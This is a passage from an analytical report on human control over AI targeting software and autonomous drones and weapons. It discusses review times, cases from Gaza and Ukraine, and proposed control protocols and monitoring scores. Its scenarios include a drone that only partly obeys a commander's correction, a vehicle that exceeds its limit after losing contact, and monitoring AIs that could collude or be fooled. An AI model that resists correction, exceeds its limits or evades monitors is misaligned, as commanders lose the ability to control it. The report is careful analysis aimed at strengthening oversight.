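The number of people who reviewed these targets is not public, but CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. The table shows how much working time teams of various sizes would have for each target if everyone worked 12 hours a day and did nothing else.

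| Team | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person (civilian-harm team after the cuts) | 43 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 10 people (civilian-harm team before the cuts) | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 people (targeting cell in the exercises) | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 2,000 people (targeting cell in 2003) | 24 hours | 70 hours |

These figures assume one person handles each target. If two people must check it, each has half as long. The figures also assume all the checking happens on the day of the strike, which is unrealistic for a target that has been on a list for years. Spreading the review of 1,000 targets over ten days would give each team ten times as long per target. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of locations were added to the target lists in the weeks before the war, so reviewers may have been busy then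 too.

The table supports the witnesses' concern most clearly for civilian-harm specialists. One adviser could not have usefully assessed 1,000 sites in a day, and even the original ten would have had to choose which sites to assess. For the targeting staff, the figures are consistent with either careful review or very little, depending on how many people Central Command assigned.

Targeting can speed up without reducing scrutiny of each target. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, an hour of work included less than two minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering and the same staff handled ten times as many targets, they would have six minutes to analyse each one, more than three times as long as before. But if a hundredth of the staff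 handled the original number of targets, they would have 36 seconds for each, about a third of the old time.

Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and targeting staff also have other jobs. Still, the calculation shows why claims about speed are incomplete without staff numbers. Commanders can use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully, attack more targets or employ fewer people.

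### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most specific claim about review times comes from anonymous testimony in the press. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One officer described reviewing dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

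According to the officers, the army approved using Lavender's lists after a manual check of a sample found that the system was right about 90% of the time. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

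Both accounts could be partly true, since the reply describes what the rules require and the officers described what they did. Settling the matter would take logs of how long analysts had each file open and what they looked at, and none are public. Six consistent accounts from people who worked with the system are meaningful evidence that 20-second reviews happened, but they can't establish how common those reviews were across the army.

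If the officers' figures are right, what the analysts checked was a bigger problem than how quickly they checked it. A list of 37,000 names that is 90% accurate contains about 3,700 mistakes. Confirming that the target is a man can catch a mistake only when the person is a woman or obviously a child, and spending ten minutes on that question would catch few more.

A shortage of analysts also does not fully explain the short reviews. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty analysts working 12-hour days could finish the longer checks in 26 days. Some suspects would have moved in that time, so analysts would have had to recheck their locations, but a fairly small team could still have spent ten minutes checking each person's identity. The officers described constant pressure for more targets, which suggests that commanders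 cared more about the pace of attacks than about careful checks.

### Lost links in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main threat to a final human check is often the loss of the radio link that carries a small attack drone's video to its pilot and the pilot's commands back. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a drone 9 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jamming 81 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Changing frequency or using directional antennas can help, but jamming from near the target gets harder to overcome as the drone approaches. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends.

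The pilot sees the target best in the last few hundred metres, where the link is also most likely to fail and the enemy can most easily break it. The last human check depends on that link. If the link fails, the drone can still attack only if authority has already passed to the machine.

In one common solution, the pilot selects a target on the video and software steers the drone the rest of the way. This isn't an autonomous weapon system as defined here, because a person selected the target. But once the link fails, nobody can cancel the attack. A drone travelling at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and a person at normal walking speed can move about 56 metres in that time. Even a pilot who checked carefully may therefore not know who is near the target when the drone explodes.

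The designer has to choose what the drone does if it loses its link to the operator. It can abort, continue to the selected target, or look for another target that fits a description. If it looks for another target, the software has to identify the target as well as fly the drone. Some manufacturers keep that decision with a person. Military Times reports that Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones are in use at the front, leaves the final strike to the operator.

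Other drones have reportedly chosen people as targets without human help. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He is a named source, but manufacturers have a commercial reason to make weapons sound effective. By this account, the last human decision was the choice of area, and nobody could then check whether a soldier in the field was wounded or surrendering.

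In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and experts who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia computer chip that steered the drone and no equipment for remote piloting, The New York Times reported. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says that people programmed the drone to fly to the area and that the AI reportedly chose which object to attack.

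Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and that it exploded near sheltering civilians after failing to clear a building. On that account, the drone may have identified its target correctly and then crashed, in which case better target recognition would not have saved these people. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building or seen the civilians, but this drone had no video link even before any jamming. The operators had in effect given their last approval before takeoff, and it covered a type of object, not whatever was next to it.

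The wreckage is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence of what the software had detected, since a chip and a missing radio do not show which object it had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even afterwards. This claim is too broad if investigators can recover stored data, but an explosion often destroys the data, and the other side usually ends up with the wreckage.

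### The case for fewer checks at the moment of attack

Supporters of more autonomy argue that a person cannot always respond in time. If a base faces more drones at once than its operators can review, a rule requiring approval for every shot leaves some drones unopposed.

They also argue that if a weapon must stop whenever it loses contact, anyone with a jammer can stop it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs an average of almost seven drones per hit at a 15% success rate, and fewer than two at 75%. Each extra launch costs money and exposes a crew to return fire. Bondar's figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would matter to people at the front.

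Even under jamming, a person can sometimes keep control of a drone until impact. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands that a radio jammer can't block. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it can't replace radio everywhere.

The argument from speed also applies much better to some targets than to others. A defender must respond to an incoming missile before it hits. But the compound in Minab had been in military records for years, and the attackers chose when to strike it. They may have had good reasons to hit many targets on the first day, such as surprise, but a commander who sets the pace of an attack can also slow it down when reviewers fall behind.

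In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who served with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues against removing the person. In August 2009, the platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

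In the essay, Ramos argues that close combat depends on reading intent and context, and that AI calculates probabilities without understanding either. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. Ramos also accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped in 2009.

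The incident does not show that human judgement would be more accurate than a machine's, because a person with experienced observers, radio contact and air support made the mistake. The agreement among those involved may also have been less reassuring than it seemed. Everyone expected an approaching enemy because of the intercepts, which could have influenced how they interpreted the movement they saw, though Ramos does not establish that this happened.

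The account is stronger evidence about responsibility. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, so nobody needed to reconstruct a database entry or recover a damaged chip to find out who had authorised the fire. By contrast, more than seven months after the Minab strike, the public still did not know who had approved the school as a target.

### Errors that checks catch

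Press reports, like accident inquiries, rarely cover the checks that worked. Suppose one team of reviewers catches 99 of the 100 mistakes on a target list, and another team misses the only mistake on its list. Each list leads to one wrongful strike and perhaps the same headline, although the first team caught a far larger share of the mistakes.

The number of known wrongful strikes is also a poor measure of how many errors got through. Minab was investigated for months because the missiles hit a school full of children. Journalists might never hear of a mistaken attack on a truck on an empty road, and if only a drone without a communications link recorded it, there may be nothing to investigate. Dividing the number of publicly known wrongful strikes by the 13,000 targets in Iran would therefore not give a reliable error rate.

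The reports also don't show whether AI has made targeting more or less accurate. The armed forces have not published the error rates for similar targets with and without the software that would be needed to tell. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the school, while Bloomberg's sources said that people trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Both could be right about Minab, but their claims don't show whether AI more often prevents mistakes or leads people to make them.

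Armed forces could answer much of this from their own records. The most useful figures would be how many targets reviewers saw, how long they spent on each, how many they rejected and why, and how many approved targets later proved wrong. The near-miss repository in the Senate's draft defence bill would collect some of these figures for autonomous weapons, but it might not cover software such as Maven that only recommends targets.

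## Proposed protocols for keeping and measuring human control

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot refer a doubtful case to anyone, and a reviewer with 1,000 targets in a day cannot look closely at each. Researchers have proposed two ways around such limits. One is to make the human decisions before the mission, when people have time to think. The other is to measure how much control people have during the mission, and to restrict the machine when that measurement falls. Nobody appears to have tested either in the field. Researchers support them with arguments and invented scenarios, one of which includes enough numbers to check.

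### Signing the decision in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when a commander cannot usefully intervene. The machine may be out of contact or acting too fast to follow, or so little may be happening that nobody could stay attentive. Devitt models the directive on the advance care directive used in hospitals, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide.

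A standing authorisation of this kind would start with a planning team: the commander, lawyers, and experts in simulation, decision-making, the technology and military operations. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence and speeding up a long underwater patrol. From the results they would decide which actions to permit and under what conditions. Devitt suggests that the directive should cover:

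- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can work in
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- how to handle and retrieve a damaged machine
- records for later review

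The commander then signs it. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using it.

In medicine, a directive carries less weight if the patient was poorly informed. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, so a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible for the decision. If the press reports about Minab are right, whoever approved the school as a target on the basis of an outdated label would not meet this demanding standard, even if the paperwork was complete.

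During the mission, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the baseline information in the directive and acts within the limits the commander signed. When contact returns, it transmits its record.

Parts of this are already normal practice. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that many weapons in use select targets according to limits that designers or operators set in advance. The invented battery's authorisation to shoot down missiles in its sector is an example. Devitt adds the rehearsal, the expert team and a signed document that investigators can examine. The proposal has no official backing, and Devitt notes that Australia, the case study, has not committed to it. Devitt does not argue that any particular autonomous weapon is justified, only that a justified one should have a directive.

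### Limits, updates and withdrawal

Devitt leaves the specific operational limits to each country. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical way to enforce such limits. Planners would pair paragraphs of a mission plan with rules that software can apply, each stating a condition and what it permits or forbids. In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains carries four of these rules on dedicated hardware. The hardware checks every manoeuvre before the drone makes it and blocks any that would break a rule, even without a radio link.

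For a military system, the rules would specify the area, the period and the classes of target. Blycha and colleagues leave a full discussion of lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, so the design is at most an outline for such weapons.

Withdrawing an authorisation is harder than granting it. In this design, a withdrawal takes effect only when it reaches the machine. If the link is down, only the limits in the plan can end the machine's authority until the link returns.

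Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack military vehicles in a valley for 60 minutes. The communications link fails after 10 minutes. Refugees enter the valley after 15, and the commander withdraws the authorisation at once. The drone cannot receive the withdrawal, so it could continue attacking for another 45 minutes. If the authorisation had been set to expire after the first 20 minutes unless renewed, the drone could have continued for only five.

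However, shorter authorisations create more work. A commander with six such drones would have to renew 18 authorisations an hour, and each renewal is worthwhile only if the commander checks the valley again.

Devitt would also have planners update the rules in the directive between operations, using what happened in the last one. Blycha and colleagues anticipate software that learns from an officer's past decisions. If the officer consistently approves one kind of action, the software can propose a rule that permits it, which the officer needs to approve only once. This would reduce referrals, but it could also turn a bad habit into a rule, because the software would learn from an officer who approved everything without looking in the same way as from a careful one.

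The design by Blycha and colleagues also limits how often the machine may refer cases to a person. If too many arrive, the system narrows the machine's authority or requires a second approver. Few proposals set a referral limit in advance, and doing so directly addresses task load. But the second approver also has limited time, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not cover the quality of a person's review.

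### When the facts change after the signature

When people make decisions in advance, the facts can change before the machine acts. Devitt takes this objection seriously, citing the Prussian general Moltke's remark that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British troops at Goose Green.

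Devitt cites a 2020 article by Morrison, which describes extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss care in enough depth to prepare for everything that might happen.

Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine. Planners may be able to find some functions whose consequences they can foresee well enough, and authorise only those. This works reasonably well for a torpedo sent to disable a particular warship, but less well for a drone searching for vehicles in a town, where the most important facts may concern the people standing next to the target. The reply therefore only partly answers the objection.

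In a hospital, relatives and doctors may realise that a directive no longer fits because the patient never imagined the present situation. For a weapon out of contact, the only check is its comparison with the baseline, and Devitt does not specify how large a difference should suspend the authorisation.

The comparison can also miss old mistakes. A machine might have detected the change at Minab if it had images from before the school had its own walls and entrance, but with only last week's images and the outdated label, it would have found that everything matched.

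Software rules have a similar gap. Blycha and colleagues discuss an online business run by AI that stays within its spending limit and deals only with approved companies, but misleads its customers about prices. The rules don't prevent this because they don't mention misleading prices. A weapon's rules on area, time and vehicle type would not protect an ambulance parked beside a permitted target unless they also covered nearby protected vehicles.

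### Giving the machine a purpose

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a different arrangement. It is based on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, setting limits, and letting them choose the method. Devitt's directive has the machine follow actions and decision paths that people worked out beforehand, whereas this version lets it devise its own actions as long as they serve the commander's intent and stay within the limits.

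Their example is fictional and involves an uncrewed vehicle, not a weapon. The vehicle carries an unconscious soldier from a battle to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes with different speeds and risks of detection. The commander picks the middle option and orders the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

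The vehicle soon starts raising too much dust. It slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and informs the commander. Later a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway along it.

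Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well. It probably did work well for the wounded soldier, since waiting for an answer might have been fatal. But the vehicle relaxed the commander's limit because it lost contact. If a weapon worked the same way, jamming would give it more freedom just when nobody could stop it.

The commander's order is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each small change or to their total. If the 7% came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total delay was 9–10%.

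Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends nearly the opposite fallback for grave actions. A mechanism outside the AI would hold the action for a limited time and abort it if authorisation did not arrive. The machine could still take less consequential actions by itself, such as changing position or gathering more sensor data. This fallback suits a planned strike on a building, where waiting usually does little harm. It suits the battery in the command post less well, because holding fire may let a missile hit the base. It would also have left the wounded soldier in the dead zone. The right fallback depends on how much harm waiting would do, so a commander's general intent is too vague to settle the choice.

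The commander also can't easily tell beforehand whether the machine has understood that intent. The fictional vehicle repeats its mission, route and main limits before leaving, which confirms that it received the order but not that it would make the choices the commander would want in a situation they hadn't discussed. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined machines' understanding in this setting.

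They still rate several principles of mission command, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, as more applicable to machines than an earlier assessment did. They base this on recent advances in AI, their literature review and their own fictional story. The story helps explain the idea but is not evidence of how often a real vehicle would choose well.

The story also doesn't show that delegation reduces the commander's load. The commander has to compare routes by time, exposure, energy use and risk of breakdown while the unit is under fire. That may still take less effort than driving the vehicle by remote control, but nobody has measured whether it does.

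### A score for human control

Even a good authorisation can fail if the machine misinterprets its orders or acts on false data. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) proposes measuring such problems during the mission. Its framework covers military systems built on large language models and similar software, which can interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use tools. It treats human control as a matter of degree that can rise and fall, rather than as simply present or absent.

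The framework uses six measures, each between 0 and 1. The names below are simplified.

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the machine's reading of an order matches what the operator meant |
| Correction | How much the machine's behaviour changes after a correction, compared with the change the operator wanted |
| Agreement | The largest gap between the machine's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment |
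| Remaining budget | How much of its allowance for irreversible actions the machine has left |
| Freshness | How recently the operator confirmed the machine's state |
| Coherence | The share of machines in a group that respond properly and act consistently with their orders |

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

Score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

A perfect result on five measures therefore cannot make up for a failure on the sixth. The score determines how much the machines may do:

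| Score | Level | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | None beyond the mission's usual limits |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More frequent checkpoints and closer review |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Self-preservation and holding position; a person must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | A preset response, such as returning to base or powering down |

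Software outside the AI enforces the restrictions, so the AI cannot reason its way around them. An opponent might still try to trigger them to disable the machines.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes an alternative score, a weighted sum of how well people can understand, predict, override and audit the system and how much time they have to intervene. The ability to override has the largest weight, 0.30. If the weights add up to 1, a weapon that nobody could override could still score 0.70. Sahoo's minimum avoids this problem, so it is safer for deciding when to restrict a weapon.

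But the minimum discards information about the other five measures. If the lowest measure is 0.58, the score is 0.58 whether the next lowest is 0.67 or 1, so Sahoo's claim that the score reflects the combined effect when two measures fall together is incorrect. A commander would have to look at all six measures to tell one problem from several.

Neither score has an established scale. The paper on cyber weapons found no published basis for its weights, and Sahoo lists calibration of the six measures as a limitation. Without that calibration, there is no evidence that 0.6 is a better threshold than 0.5 or 0.7 for starting to restrict a machine.

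### A budget for irreversible actions

The remaining-budget measure addresses the risk that many small, permitted steps add up to something serious. Each action gets a score for how hard it is to undo. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The machine keeps a running total and must stop and request a new authorisation when the total reaches the commander's budget. A group of machines also has a shared budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones each have a budget of 5.0 but share a budget of 25.0, so they cannot all use their full individual budgets.

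This is an appealing way to save an operator's attention, because the commander makes one decision about the total instead of approving each minor step. But it relies on scoring the actions sensibly, and the harm from a step often depends on circumstances that a fixed score leaves out.

The example also restricts drones much sooner than the budget suggests. The remaining share of the budget is one of the six measures, so it can lower the overall score by itself. Once a drone has used more than 2.0 of its 5.0, less than 60% remains, and it may take only reversible actions. Since no action uses more than 1.0, the drone can never use more than 3.0 without a top-up.

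A commander might reasonably think that a budget of 5.0 allows five weapon releases, when it allows three at most. The framework is also supposed to alert the commander when 30% of the budget is left and stop the drone when none is left, but under these rules the budget would never fall to either level. For a strike drone, the error is on the cautious side, but an operator needs to know in advance when a weapon will stop responding to requests to fire.

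### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo demonstrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Scheduled checkpoints take place every 15 minutes.

| Minute | Event | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | False sensor data persuades three drones that there is a high-value target | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard it, and one only partly obeys | 0.58 | Restricted |
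| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | The commander confirms the drones' states at a checkpoint | 0.86 | Normal |

The example is most valuable at minute 28, when the noncompliant drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. A log of orders and acknowledgements would have recorded a successful correction. The framework measures the drone's behaviour, so it detects that the order had too little effect, which a person watching eight drones might easily miss.

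The commander then starts a "belief reset", which returns the drone's confidence in the disputed assessments to a neutral level and rebuilds those assessments from sources the operator has verified. The restrictions last about five minutes, which may be fast enough for surveillance, but the battery in the command post has only 30 seconds for a doubtful track. A score like this is better for deciding whether a machine should keep its authority for the next part of a mission than for judging a single shot.

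The scenario calculates its correction measure inconsistently. At minute 28, Sahoo divides the drone's 40% response by a required 60% to get 0.67. At the start and after the reset, the measure is the raw response, 0.92 and 0.88. Using the raw response at minute 28 would lower the overall score from 0.58 to 0.40, on the edge of the level where drones can do little more than hold their position.

The recovery at minute 45 is also unexplained. A score of 0.86 requires every measure to be at least that high, but the drones had only 71% of their budget left at minute 33, and the budget does not refill over time. To reach 0.86, the commander would have had to more than double the budget or cancel over half the recorded spending. The scenario includes neither step, although the budget exists to require a fresh human authorisation.

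More fundamentally, the agreement measure counts disagreement with the operator as a loss of control. In this scenario the operator correctly disagrees with the drones, but on USS Vincennes a belief reset could have replaced the ship's correct altitude data with the crew's mistake. Sahoo recognises that an operator may be mistaken or compromised and relies on higher-level monitoring to detect this, but none of the six measures does so.

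### The operator's workload

Sahoo lists operator cognitive load as a limitation and calls for checking the framework's total demands against human factors research. The scenario allows a rough estimate of the task load.

At a checkpoint, each drone summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, what has changed and what it will do next. The operator has to confirm or correct this summary. Confirming each of the eight drones separately every 15 minutes takes 32 confirmations an hour. At one minute each, they take 32 minutes, with about 12 seconds for each of the summary's five parts. At two minutes each, they take 64 minutes, which one person can't fit into an hour.

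Even this schedule is too relaxed for the framework's own thresholds. Freshness falls steadily after each confirmation:

Freshness = 1 − (time since last confirmation / maximum time)

Sahoo does not state the maximum, but the scenario implies one. At minute 23, freshness is 0.85, so it has lost 0.15 in the eight minutes since a scheduled checkpoint. At that rate, it would fall to about 0.72 just before the next one. The figure for minute 28 implies about 0.77, assuming no extra checkpoint in between. Both are below 0.8, where the framework starts to require more frequent checkpoints.

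So the score would leave the normal range before every routine checkpoint even if nothing had gone wrong. At the rate implied by minute 23, operators would have to confirm each drone about every 10.7 minutes to prevent this.

| Time between checkpoints | Confirmations per hour | Work at 1 minute each | Work at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 32 | 32 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 10.7 minutes | 45 | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |

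None of these figures includes answering alerts, correcting drones or watching the river. In the four-drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, drones went unnoticed for most of the time they spent waiting, so a real operator would probably miss some checkpoints.

A missed checkpoint limits the drone to reversible actions, which is a sensible fallback for surveillance. But lower freshness also leads to more checkpoints, so an operator who falls behind gets more work. This happens in the scenario at minute 23, when the commander has to hold more frequent checkpoints just as the false target also needs attention.

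A single confirmation covering all eight drones would cut the number of confirmations to four an hour, and the paper does not rule this out. A person or a system would then have to combine eight summaries into one without leaving out any that conflicts with the others.

The more serious problem is that the score doesn't account for the operator's state. The rival score for cyber weapons counts the time available to intervene, but an exhausted operator may have plenty of time and still not use it well. In Sahoo's framework, confirming a summary restores freshness to 1.0 whether the operator studied it for two minutes or didn't read it at all, so the fastest way to keep the score high is to press "confirm" without reading.

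Automation bias can raise the agreement measure in the same way. Suppose the commander had adopted the three drones' confidence in the false report at minute 23. The gap between them would have closed. With the other measures unchanged, the score for those drones would have been 0.85 instead of 0.64, and they would have stayed in normal operations. The framework would have recorded good human control even though the commander and the drones were relying on the same false report.

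A control score could include evidence about the operator, such as how many checkpoints are awaiting review, how long each summary stays open, or whether the operator catches planted errors. Reading time is easy to record but is weak evidence, because a person can leave a page open while doing something else. Planted errors test more directly whether the operator is checking carefully, but they suit training better than live operations.

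### Who checks the monitoring AI

Sahoo suggests investigating the use of another AI for routine monitoring. If the monitoring AI passed only one summary in eight to the operator, who would then have four to examine each hour, the operator could spend several minutes on each. The AI could also compare all eight drones continuously, which no person can do.

Someone must then verify that the monitoring AI passes on the right summaries. Rechecking everything it clears would eliminate the savings in the operator's workload, but if the operator rechecks nothing, a single mistake by the monitoring AI can lead to an error of omission that leaves a faulty drone in normal operations.

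Testing the monitoring AI before a mission, when there is more time, can provide some assurance. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of problems, testers would need to run about 300 independent problem cases without a single miss. But the result would apply only to problems similar to those tested, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create different ones.

The monitoring AI should also be as independent as possible of the system it monitors. If it relied on the same falsified sensor data as the three drones, it might well reach the same wrong conclusion. Blycha and colleagues cite research finding that a language model used as an evaluator rates its own output more favourably than other models' output. They also cite work on using one copy of a model to monitor another, which needs safeguards against the two colluding.

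The proposed design lets the monitoring software narrow a machine's authority or refer a case to a person, but not approve an action that would otherwise need human approval. This restriction is useful for a weapon because a false alarm cannot start an attack. It gives less protection when the software misses a problem, since the machine keeps the authority it already had. Too many false alarms would also bring back the workload that the software was supposed to remove.

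## How a protocol could divide the checks

None of these proposals fits the operator in the command post, who has 30 seconds to decide about a doubtful track. The protocol below combines their more useful parts with what the experiments and accidents suggest. Nobody has tested it, and an armed force would have to replace its assumed times with times measured with its own crews.

A protocol could leave the operator one judgement to make at the moment of transfer and assign every other check to people who have more time or to software that can do it faster.

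| Who or what | Checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Planners and the commander | Permitted targets, area and period; expected civilian harm; the fallback; the number of operators | Before the mission |
| Software | Position, time, the operator's permission, whether transponder codes and flight plans are loaded | Throughout the mission |
| Operator | Whether the target is what it seems, and whether anything important has changed | At the transfer |
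| Second person | The same judgement, without seeing the first answer | At the transfer, in rare and grave cases |
| Reviewers | Whether the attack kept to its limits, and how well crews catch errors | Afterwards |

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in Technology and Society by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. A pilot about to release a bomb is busy and under stress, so a check at that moment is likely to fail. But planners make mistakes too. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, partly because of faulty maps and a review that missed the error. This protocol therefore gives each planned target an expiry date, after which the software rejects the target until someone has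 compared it with new images.

Planners also set the level of human control, which can vary with the mission and the place. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini add that loitering, swarming and learned decision-making should always count in favour of stricter control, because they can make a weapon less predictable.

Some cases should never reach the operator. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends asking for approval only when there is more time than a competent reviewer needs. When there isn't, the system should act within limits that people set beforehand. A rocket eight seconds from impact would leave too little time for review, so the commander has to decide in advance how to handle such rockets.

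A second check is worth its time only if it is independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The protocol therefore reserves second checks for decisions such as a planned strike beside a hospital. Two people answer separately, and the weapon does not fire if they disagree.

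### From machine to person

The table divides the 30 seconds in the command post. It assumes a rested, trained operator who is not already doing another task.

| Seconds | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Notices the alarm and presses "take" | Blocks automatic fire on this track, queries its transponder again and requests the neighbouring battery's radar data |
| 3–11 | Reads the briefing | Checks the sector, the time and the operator's permission |
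| 11–23 | Judges what the track is | Adds new evidence as it arrives |
| 23–25 | Presses "missile", "aircraft" or "can't tell" | Saves the answer, then shows its own classification |
| 25–27 | Presses "fire" or "hold" | Checks that the approval covers this track and is still valid |
| 27–30 | – | Sends the command to the launcher or applies the fallback |

The software refers a track to the operator when its classification score is below the threshold for automatic fire. The briefing covers the track's origin and path, nearby flights, and whatever has changed since a person last looked at it. The operator then makes the judgement, which nobody can delegate to the software because the software has already failed to make it.

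Most of the time saved comes from replacing the radio call to the next battery, which would have taken ten of the operator's twelve seconds for checking. Software can request the same data while the operator reads. The reply is little help if the same interference affects both radars.

Someone else has to be ready in case the operator doesn't respond. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing AI software agents, treats an unavailable person as a failure the system must handle, with a time-out, another approver, a safe fallback or termination. In the command post, passing the track to a second operator after three seconds would be too late, because that person would also need 27 seconds and the answer would arrive at second 30 instead of 27. The alarm therefore has to sound at both consoles at once, and whoever presses "take" first gets the track.

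The approval covers one track, one launcher and the evidence on the screen at that moment. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a paper on approvals for AI agents, explains that a log entry recording a person's approval does not identify what the person approved. It proposes a structured record that software must check before acting. Here the launcher makes that check, and the approval lapses if the software merges the track with another.

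If no valid answer arrives by second 27, the battery holds fire on anything that might carry a crew, unless the commander has signed a narrow exception. The software also sounds the base's shelter alarm at second 0. This takes none of the operator's time and gives people some protection if holding fire is the wrong choice.

### From person to machine

When authority passes to the weapon, the person has to judge before the weapon has found its targets:

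1. **Trigger:** the operator requests automatic fire, or the number of missile tracks reaches a limit in the standing authorisation, such as eight.
2. **Briefing:** the screen shows what the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and whether a track is already waiting, so that firing would start at once.
3. **Judgement:** the operator decides whether the situation still fits the authorisation, for example whether friendly aircraft have entered the sector.
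4. **Acceptance:** the operator confirms the limits, and the software accepts control only if it has current flight plans and transponder codes.
5. **Record:** the software saves the briefing, the limits and the operator's answer.
6. **Fallback:** the authority ends after ten minutes unless the operator renews it, and the battery returns to approval mode.

The warning about a waiting track addresses the Patriot order to bring launchers "to ready", which unintentionally started an attack. The check on transponder codes would have revealed that the battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes, though the aircraft might not have replied even with them.

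Transfers between people need the same list of changes. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Technology and Society reports that one controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was in contact with the fighters, did not know this. At a shift change, the outgoing operator would review the open cases and recent clearances, and the incoming operator would confirm each one before taking over.

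### What belongs on the screen

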